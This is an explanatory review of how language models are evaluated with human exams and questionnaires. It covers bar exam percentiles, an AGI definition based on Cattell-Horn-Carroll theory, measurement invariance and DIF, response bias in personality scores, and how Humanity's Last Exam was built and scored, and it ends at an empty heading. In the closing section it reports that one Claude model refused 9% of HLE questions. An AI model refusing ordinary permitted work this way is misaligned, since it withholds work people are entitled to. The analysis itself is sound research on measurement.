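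The next step was a universal test, meant for people, animals and machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, explain that every test taker gets the same task, through an interface suited to its kind. A person might see a task on a screen, while a program receives the same information as numbers. A fair interface must not add information about the task or hide any. The test starts with simple tasks and adjusts their complexity and speed to the test taker's performance.

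In a first trial of a simplified version, people did not clearly beat some standard learning algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that this version did not measure intelligence properly and listed possible reasons, including patterns that were too simple and the lack of social behaviour. Even if a test's difficulty can be defined without a human population, its maker still needs evidence that it measures the right quality. Human tests have decades of such evidence, though it concerns people.

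### Language models sit exams

By 2022, researchers could give a program the text of an exam written for people. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did much better than guessing on the multiple-choice part of the exam that American lawyers must pass, but trailed human candidates by about 17%. Three months later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that its successor, GPT-4, scored at about the 90th percentile on the full exam.

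OpenAI got the exams from public materials, combined the multiple-choice and written scores using each exam's published method, and estimated what percentage of human candidates scored lower than GPT-4. It had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams, but a minority of the questions were in the training data. OpenAI therefore also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. The table shows some of the percentiles.

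| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT, for law school admission | about 40th | about 88th |
| GRE Verbal, for graduate school admission | about 63rd | about 99th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP Calculus BC, for final-year school pupils | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics competition | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
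| Codeforces, competitive programming | below 5th | below 5th |

These results are old, but they show that human exams measured progress fairly well. GPT-3.5 scored low or in the middle on many of the exams, which left plenty of room for a better model to score higher. GPT-4's performance was also uneven. It scored at the 99th percentile on one verbal exam but near the bottom in English literature, which would be rare for a person.

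Scores soon approached the maximum. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report on Meta's models, compared seven models on several of the same exams. On GRE Verbal, four of the seven scored 166 or 167 out of 170. OpenAI had reported 169 for the older GPT-4 in its own run of the exam, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence of which model is better.

The bar exam percentile also depended on who else had sat the exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), summarising a reanalysis by Martinez, explains that the figure was based on the February exam in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and they score well below candidates in general. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 stays the same, but its percentile falls when the comparison group includes the stronger July candidates. The paper adds that the researchers who graded the answers did not use the standard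 marking guides and presented only GPT-4's best performances.

### From single exams to a map of human abilities

Researchers also kept giving models IQ tests. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), for example, cites a study from the same year that used verbal and visual ones. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists derived this structure from a century of factor analysis.

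Hendrycks and colleagues give ten broad abilities 10 points each, so a perfect total is 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
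| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but their zeros for memory storage are the best evidence in favour of this approach. The tasks include recalling today what someone said yesterday, which nearly everyone can do and no bar exam would test. Psychologists measure memory because people differ in how good theirs is, so their tests can reveal that a machine has none. Factor analysis can't identify abilities that don't vary between people, but Hendrycks and colleagues add some questions about shared knowledge, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. These common-sense questions are worth 2 of the 100 points, and each model scored 2.

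*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for building on a century of test construction and for using population norms. The credit for norms seems too generous. Norms come from people taking the original tests under standard conditions, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues provide a list of tasks that anyone can grade by hand, and they accept that graders may reach different totals. They also say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires.

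Other responses question the total score and the theory itself. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for a complete lack of some ability. A stricter way of combining the same ten scores lowers GPT-5 to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a total can hide such a gap, and they advise reporting all ten scores. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether applying a theory of human abilities to language models is a category error.

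Google DeepMind's proposal keeps the comparison with people but replaces the old tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) find that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They want new, unpublished tasks for ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, with some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI systems, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Each system's score for a faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

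This would fix the problem with the bar exam's norm group, but the profiles published so far are for hypothetical systems. Percentiles also work badly for abilities that everyone shares. If everyone in the sample gets full marks on a task, a system outperforms 0% of them whether it gets full marks or fails completely. Combining many tasks into one score for a faculty would reduce the problem, but for the easiest tasks the pass rate is more informative.

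### What the arguments for human tests support

The clearest advantage of human tests is that their score distributions are known, so a model's score can be compared with people's. These distributions don't help to rank models, because converting two models' scores on the same exam to percentiles can't reverse their order. It can only change how large the gap looks, or hide it. On AP Biology, for example, 15% of candidates get the top mark, so a model with that mark could be anywhere from the 85th percentile up.

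Test makers have refined their items over a long time, which partly supports both uses. Removing faulty items makes scores more trustworthy for any test taker. Most test makers also wrote their questions without machines in mind, so they did not pick them to make models look good or bad. But items that separate people may not separate models, as the GRE Verbal scores from 2024 show.

Breadth strongly supports using a large battery of tests but only weakly supports using any single exam. A profile of abilities shows where a model falls short of people, if people have done the same tasks. It can also rank two models if one does at least as well as the other on every ability. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table, so it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. If each model leads on some abilities, the ranking depends on the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues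 describe their equal weights as one reasonable choice among many.

Human tests are also easy for the public to understand. Most people know roughly what a bar exam is, and far fewer could interpret a score on MMLU. This is a good reason to report an exam result, but it doesn't justify using the result to compare models with people or to rank models. Familiarity can even mislead readers, who may hear that a model beat 90% of candidates and think it could do 90% of a lawyer's work.

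Exams are most relevant when a model will do work for which people must pass them. A pass is a criterion-referenced result, so the dispute over the bar exam's norm group doesn't affect it. *Defining Intelligence* concludes that the evidence so far points to "artificial achievement and expertise" more than to artificial intelligence, but a law firm may need only the expertise. For this purpose an exam can compare a model with qualified people and rank models, until all the models pass easily. However, a pass doesn't show that a model has the basic skills examiners take for granted in people. Burnell and colleagues consider it critical to test a system on the actual work before using it, whatever its scores on cognitive tests.

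## Does the same question measure the same thing in a person and in a model?

A lawyer and a language model can get the same score on a bar exam. Their scores indicate equal legal ability only if answering the questions depends on that ability in the same way for both. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. They usually check it across groups of people who take the same test, such as native and non-native speakers of a language. In the last few years, researchers have begun to check it for models, but most of their evidence comes from personality questionnaires and applies only partly to exams.

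### The factor equation

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain invariance with an equation for the answer to a single item i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the answer, for example a number from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). The latent trait, such as extraversion, is ξ (xi). The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how much the answer rises, on average, when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept αᵢ (alpha) is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero. If the scale puts the average person at zero, αᵢ is that person's expected answer. The last term, εᵢ (epsilon), covers everything else that affects the answer, including chance.

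Suppose the item is "I enjoy talking to strangers", with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5. An outgoing person with ξ = 1 will answer 3.5 on average. In another country, where people think it rude to talk to strangers, the loading is the same but the intercept is 2.5. An equally outgoing person there will answer 3.0 on average, and anyone who compares the raw answers will wrongly conclude that she is only as outgoing as the average person in the first country.

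In 1993 Meredith stated the full condition for invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of answers and g is the test taker's group. The condition means that once we know someone's trait level, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. Groups may still differ in the trait itself. If one country has more outgoing people, its average answer will be higher, but that difference doesn't violate the condition.

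A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only the loadings λ to match. The two countries in the example meet it because the answers of outgoing and shy people differ by the same amount in both. Researchers can therefore compare differences between people within each country, but not the countries' averages. If the loading in the second country were zero, outgoing and shy people there would give the same answers on average, so the item wouldn't measure extraversion.

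Researchers can't observe ξ, so they usually use confirmatory factor analysis, in which they fit the equation to each group's answers and test whether the estimated values differ. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a language model lacks a personality. Researchers can only test whether the equation that explains people's answers explains the model's answers equally well.

### Equal ability, different chances

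For right-or-wrong items, psychometricians usually look for differential item functioning, or DIF. An item shows DIF when test takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

Suppose a pupil and a model both have an ability of θ = 0 in chemistry and answer two items, each with a discrimination of a = 1.5 for pupils and models alike. The first item asks for the formula of a rare compound. Its difficulty is b = 0 for pupils but −1 for models, which have been trained on many formulas, so the pupil has a 50% chance of answering correctly and the model has 82%. The second item asks for the volume shown in a drawing of a measuring cylinder. Its difficulty is 0 for pupils and +1 for models, so the pupil again has a 50% chance and the model has 18%. Both have an expected score of one out of two, so the total doesn't reveal that each item differs in difficulty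 for pupils and models.

To detect DIF, analysts match test takers from the two groups on ability, usually estimated from the test itself, and compare their success on each item. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) cautions that this analysis needs at least hundreds of test takers in each group for every item. It also cautions that an item with DIF may be fair, because the groups may really differ in a part of the subject that the test is supposed to cover. For example, a chemistry test can fairly include reading a measuring cylinder, even if models are bad at it.

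DIF analysis can also miss a problem that affects every item. Its matching relies on the test itself, so it finds only items that are out of line with the others. If a model had seen the whole test during training, every item would become easier for it, and its estimated ability would go up without any single item standing out.

### Why the human version of a test may not apply

Sühr and colleagues give two reasons why a test for people may not work for models. The first is population mismatch. Test makers estimate an item's loading from the answers of a particular population. Even among people, a test made for one population may not suit another, as with a college admission test given to small children. The Big Five Inventory-2, for example, is a personality questionnaire for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so nobody knows in advance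 whether the loadings hold for it.

The second reason is construct mismatch. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by studying the behavior of people, who have bodies and live among other people. The traits worth measuring in a model may be different. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human personality test to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

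Population mismatch is easier to test, because researchers can re-estimate the loadings on models' answers. Construct mismatch takes longer to settle. Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition by Borsboom and others, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. Psychologists needed decades of experiments after 1974 to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory, and no comparable body of work exists on model personality.

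Some researchers have found that a model's average Big Five scores resemble people's. Sühr and colleagues consider this weak evidence. In one human sample, the average scores for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a 1-to-5 scale, so almost any response pattern that produces middling scores will resemble the human averages.

A model may give the same answer to every item. Personality questionnaires contain forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and reverse-keyed items, where it indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Scorers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items, so on a five-point scale a 4 becomes a 2. A model that answers 4 to everything therefore scores 4 on half of a balanced questionnaire and 2 on the other half, for an average of 3, which is a typical score for a person.

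Comparing a model's average scores with people's can't count against the claim that the model has a personality, because if the averages differ, a researcher can say that the model has a different personality from most people.

### One item in people and in GPT-4

In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues compare the human and model loadings of a statement from the open-mindedness scale, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The human loadings come from 470 people. For the model, they gave the 60-item questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, with its settings allowing random variation in its answers. They then estimated the loadings with principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis.

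| Trait | Loading in people | Loading in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

By a common rule of thumb, an item belongs to a trait if its loading is at least 0.3 in absolute value. The item meets this rule only for open-mindedness in people, and for no trait in GPT-4. The squared loading is the share of the item's variance that the trait accounts for, which is 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4.

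The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because the human answers vary across 470 different people, while GPT-4's vary across repeated runs of a single model. If one person took the questionnaire a hundred times, her answers would vary too, but mostly for reasons unrelated to how open-minded she is. We would therefore expect a low loading from repeated runs even if GPT-4 had a perfectly stable level of open-mindedness. GPT-4's answers to 18 of the 60 items also never changed between runs, so the researchers had to drop those items.

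Sühr and colleagues used repeated runs because nobody has settled which models would make up a representative sample. They also report finding no invariance in other set-ups, such as telling the model to answer as various made-up people, which they had tried in an earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023).

### Agreeing with opposite statements

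A more direct comparison treats each model as one test taker. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. Ten of the models were proprietary and available in spring 2026, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 46 had public weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

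Meyer and colleagues wanted to separate the trait from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says. In their model, a test taker has a trait level θ and a bias b, and the scale has a midpoint m. Leaving chance aside,

average answer to forward-keyed items = θ + b

average answer to reverse-keyed items = 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint, an anxious person with θ = 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. A test taker with θ = 3 and a bias of +1 averages 4 on both, so it agrees both that it worries about things and that it keeps its cool.

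The trait raises one average and lowers the other, while the bias shifts both in the same direction. If the trait and the bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages across test takers is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. So the averages correlate negatively when test takers differ mainly in the trait, and positively when they differ mainly in bias.

| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
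|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

The share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. This share is 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models. When the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items are excluded, the correlations stay between +0.55 and +0.74. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation also hardly changes the result, so trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain it.

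These shares describe differences between models, so they depend on how much the models' traits vary as well as on how biased the models are. If developers had trained all 56 models to be equally calm, even a small bias would account for most of the remaining differences. Meyer and colleagues therefore also estimated each model's bias. Bias declined only slightly with size among the public models. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. These figures are rough because there were only ten proprietary models, and more capable models may be even less biased.

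The researchers then looked at 29 scales and tasks, five from the personality questionnaire and 24 on risk-taking. Some of the tasks require choices instead of self-descriptions, for example between a safe option A and a risky option B. If B is always the risky option, a model that tends to pick the letter B regardless of content will seem risk-seeking.

For each scale or task, researchers calculated how consistent the answers were, meaning how strongly answers to different items correlated with one another. Psychologists often take high consistency as a sign that the items measure one trait. In models, consistency depended almost entirely on the design of the scale. Its correlation with the proportion of reverse-keyed items was −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96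 for models, which would be excellent in a human study. On balanced scales, consistency fell to around zero.

Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale and others towards the high end. Developers train models to be agreeable, which could make them say yes too often, but that doesn't seem to explain leanings in both directions. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

### Do the five traits appear in models?

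If a Big Five questionnaire measures the same things in models as in people, models' answers should also reveal five fairly distinct traits. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested this on 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires made sense as descriptions of a language model. The original items did not fit models well enough, since an item such as "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life. Items adapted for models could fit well enough.

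Even the best questionnaire barely distinguished the models, as differences between them accounted for only 3% of the variance in total scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable from one another, with correlations of 0.92 or more, which means that any two of them shared at least about 85% of their variance.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that this training shifted their scores towards socially desirable traits. This may explain the merging, though it has not been proven. Being organised, friendly, calm and curious all sound good, so a model that tends to pick the flattering answer will score well on all of them at once. Meyer and colleagues found a different common element, since most of their models had trait estimates near the midpoint and differed mainly in bias. The two studies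 used different models and items, but in both, the scores do little to distinguish five separate traits.

Smaller studies had found similar problems. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two personality questionnaires and concluded that the traits may not exist in models. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025), none of six models reproduced the four styles of humour that a humour questionnaire measures, whereas subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with one another. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) starts from failures like these and examines the structure that does appear when a varied set of models answers questionnaires written for people.

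There are exceptions. According to the review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), Ye and colleagues analysed models' free writing about values instead of their ratings, and largely recovered the circular arrangement of values that the psychologist Schwartz proposed for people. Lee and colleagues added detailed scenarios to the usual abstract statements and found sensible relations between traits. So the rating format may cause some of the failures.

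Models can also reproduce the human pattern when they predict other people's answers. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 people on one questionnaire and asked them to predict the same people's answers on six others. The predictions showed the same correlations between questionnaires as the human answers, but stronger. A model can evidently reproduce how traits go together in people without having those traits itself. The human answers in such comparisons have flaws too. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, acknowledges that people also tend to overrate their own work, so the audit can't show how much of the gap between models and people on that self-rating scale comes from the models.

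### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A questionnaire could still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* checked this for 17 models. It used established tests of sexism, racism and moral values and paired each with a task that resembles ordinary use.

To measure sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates and counted stereotypical words, such as those about ability for men and warmth for women. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who described themselves as white or Black, and compared how well off those neighbourhoods were. To measure moral values, they had the models give advice on everyday dilemmas.

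The researchers first tested reliability. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 144 people. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many of the models' answers, though it should make no difference. The small model Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on the racism test. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% of its answers on the sexism test but 62% on the moral questionnaire.

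The tests correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and those that scored higher on valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant on the usual two-sided test. Neither does, so they are modest support for the similarity to people.

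Test scores predicted the models' behaviour poorly, with negative or weakly positive correlations for all three qualities. On sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst in the tasks tended to get the best test scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with phrases about their warm and generous spirit.

This may be because a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's training against offensive opinions, while a request for a reference letter does not. Some of the mismatch may also come from the tasks, since there was only one for each quality and counting words is a crude way to measure sexism. Still, someone who used the questionnaires to pick the least biased model for writing letters might have picked one of the worst.

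### From personality to right-or-wrong questions

Much of this evidence doesn't carry over to exams, because a preference for one end of a rating scale can create a personality profile but not a good exam score. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always chooses A gets 25%, the same as it would get on average by guessing. Models do favor certain options on exams, and Sühr and colleagues cite research in which changing the order of the answers lowered scores on MMLU. But such a preference mostly reduces a model's score.

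A model's description of itself on a questionnaire may not match its behaviour. This problem doesn't carry over to exams either, because solving an equation is the behaviour being tested.

Test makers estimate the difficulty and discrimination of an exam item from people's answers, and those values may not hold for language models. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) examined this with China's college entrance exam, using the Rasch model, which simplifies the two-parameter model by giving every item the same discrimination. The language models' results fitted the human pattern of difficulty poorly.

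If a pupil at θ = 1 takes four items with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −2, 0, 2 and 4, her chances of getting them right are about 95%, 73%, 27% and 5%, and her expected score is 2. A model with a 50% chance on every item also has an expected score of 2. A teacher can use the pupil's score to make a good guess at which items she got right and which similar items she would pass, but can't do the same with the model's score.

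The models in that study are now old, and a poor overall fit doesn't show which items are responsible. DIF analysis can identify those items. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied it to human learners and six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Such studies are much more directly relevant to exam scores than any personality questionnaire is, but there are still few of them.

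Invariance can also fail between two models. Sühr and colleagues count 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions in MMLU. Extra training in law raises a model's average, but it would be absurd to say that it also raises the model's general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues accept that such a benchmark can still be useful for ranking models, and object only to reading the score as a measurement of a trait like intelligence.

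How much a failure of invariance matters depends on the claim. If a model solves 95% of a fair sample of quadratic equations, it can solve quadratic equations, even if it does so differently from a pupil. Invariance is essential when someone uses the score to infer things the exam didn't test, as teachers routinely do with pupils. The personality studies are strong evidence against applying human questionnaires to models unchanged, but they are only a reason to check whether invariance holds for exams.

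### Imperfect invariance and repeatable profiles

Defenders of human tests as benchmarks can reply that strict invariance often fails between groups of people too, for instance when a questionnaire is translated. Psychologists usually keep the test, identify the items that function differently, estimate separate values for those items in each group and base the comparison on the rest. If the test is otherwise reliable, the remaining error may be small. By this standard, a few such items wouldn't disqualify a test for models.

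This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect invariance, and it may justify using many exams, but it doesn't justify using the personality questionnaires. Translation may shift some intercepts and loadings, but the trait normally still accounts for much of how people answer. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items changed sign on all five traits. When a bias affects every item, there is no obvious set of sound items on which to base a comparison.

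Another reply is that the answers can't be pure noise, because models often produce much the same profile when they retake a questionnaire, and different models produce recognisably different profiles. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tests how reproducible these profiles are by having each model answer the same questionnaires in several independent runs, in both Chinese and English.

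A repeatable profile shows that something about the model is stable, and it could help tell one model from another. But the stable thing may be the response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found to be steady in direction and size within a questionnaire. A model that always answers 4 will score 4 for extraversion on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and 3 on a balanced one. It will get the same two scores in every run and in either language. Repeating either questionnaire can't show which score is right, or whether the model has any extraversion to measure.

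To find out, researchers have to change something and predict the result. They can check whether a score from forward-keyed items predicts answers to reverse-keyed ones, or predicts behaviour. Sühr and colleagues point out that models also allow a test that would be impossible with people. Researchers can alter a model's training data, parameters or prompt and see whether the score changes as their theory predicts. If they trained a model to take fewer risks, for example, its score on a valid measure of risk-taking should fall, whichever letter marks the risky option.

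## What do deliberately hard questions show about models?

A test question can be hard for people, as medical exam questions are, or hard for current models. Benchmark makers collect the second kind by trying questions on the best models available and keeping those the models fail. A question can be hard for one group and easy for the other, so it matters which kind of difficulty a benchmark maker selected for.

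### Do models fail the questions that people find hard?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how hard the questions on four exams were for people and for models. The human difficulty values came from tests on real students. For the exam that American doctors must pass, more than 300 medical students answered each question. The researchers gave the same questions to 21 models and used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty for them, as if they were a class of pupils. They calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of difficulties, which is 1 if the order of difficulty is the same for people and models and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

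| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation | Share of all questions that about 90% of models solve | Same share among the third hardest for people | Share of the third easiest for people that most models fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 36% | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 46% | 26% | 0% |
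| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 55% | 32% | 1.3% |

All four correlations are positive but weak. If a benchmark maker had picked the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, nearly all the models would have solved most of them.

The correlations are low partly because the exams were too easy for the models. About 500 of the 667 medical questions were solved by at least 19 of the 21 models. Those questions were almost equally easy for the models, so their order of difficulty is largely chance and can't closely match the human order. Few of the medical questions were hard for the models, so the low correlation doesn't mean that a different set was hard for them than for people.

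The last column is evidence against the idea that models often fail what people find easy. In the easiest third, there were almost no questions that most of the models failed. But these are still exam questions, and exam writers leave out what nearly everyone knows. The column also counts only failures that most of the models share, so individual models could have gaps it doesn't show.

Other studies have found anything from weak to strong agreement between models and people on which questions are harder. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In the best case, the order of difficulty based on GPT-3.5's answers nearly matched the order based on people's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But the estimated difficulties were typically off by 1.9 points, on a scale where the questions ranged only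 from −2 to 2. When Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer 15 fraction problems as a typical pupil would, the correlation was 0.24. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.35, based on the answers of 65 models.

The highest figure comes from an old model, GPT-3.5, perhaps because it failed many questions. A model has to fail some questions before anyone can tell which ones it finds hard. One study that Zhou and colleagues review found that smaller models sometimes match people better than larger ones do.

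Benchmark makers can't easily avoid this problem by asking a model which questions people find hard. When Li and colleagues tried this, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. Wang and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were for students.

Difficulty can also mean how much experts disagree about a task. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, analysed 890 results in which language models marked short answers written by schoolchildren. Hardy found no sign that models agreed less with human markers on questions where two human markers often disagreed with each other. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for models to mark.

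This result fits the weak correlations on exams, but it concerns agreement between markers rather than how many test takers succeed. It also covers only ten questions, so a modest relation could easily have gone undetected.

### Rare knowledge

A question's difficulty for people depends on how many of them have learned the material, as well as on how much thinking it takes. A fact that few people know may still appear often in a model's training data. For example, few people know which enzyme is missing in a rare hereditary disease, because few study medicine, but many textbooks and revision guides give the answer. Developers train large models on trillions of words of text, more than a thousand times the 300 million or so that someone would get through by reading fifty long books a year for sixty years.

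The results from Li and colleagues fit this explanation. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered 71% of the medical questions correctly but only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions, although the medical exam is for future doctors and the SAT is for school pupils. Memorised facts help much more with a diagnosis than with a new equation. The gap had nearly closed for GPT-5, which scored 95% and 92%. The comparison is imperfect because the exams differ in format and the models may have seen some of the questions during training.

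Some knowledge is rare in text as well as among people. One published question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. If only a few anatomy papers mention this, a model may not have retained it and won't be able to work it out by reasoning alone. Whether a question is hard for people also depends on which people are answering. Another question in the benchmark is about the standard pitch accent of the Japanese word for "younger brother". Most people in the world don't know it, but millions of Japanese speakers pronounce the word correctly every day, even if they don't know the technical name of the pattern.

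### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known benchmark whose questions had to be hard for models. Two American organisations, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built it with nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (HLE consortium, 2026) describes the process.

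Contributors wrote each question with a short answer that a computer could check and a full solution. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and they made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1). Questions without images also went to two more OpenAI models. Every model had to fail a question that asked for an exact answer, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

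Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these and reduced them to about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private to check whether developers had tuned models to the public set. Mathematics makes up 41% of the public questions. The organisers also removed questions that models could easily answer with a web search.

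Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) kept questions that almost no model in its trial group could answer, which is close to the opposite of how test makers select items for people. Such questions can't separate the models in that group, so they are worth keeping only if later models will answer some of them.

Later models did. The table shows how scores have risen.

| Model | Score on HLE | Used to screen the questions? |
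|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | No |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.9% | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% | No |

The HLE consortium published the scores up to GPT-5. In early 2025, o1's 8.0% was the best score on the full set. The scores for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic reported the last score in November 2026.

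The scores aren't all comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 used tools, while the early models didn't. Developers have also had access to the public questions since early 2025, so some of the answers may be in training data. Refusals also make the scores harder to compare. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions, and in the run by Artificial Analysis, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a fallback. Still, the rise from 8% to more than 50% is too large to be explained by small differences in testing.

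### Scores near zero

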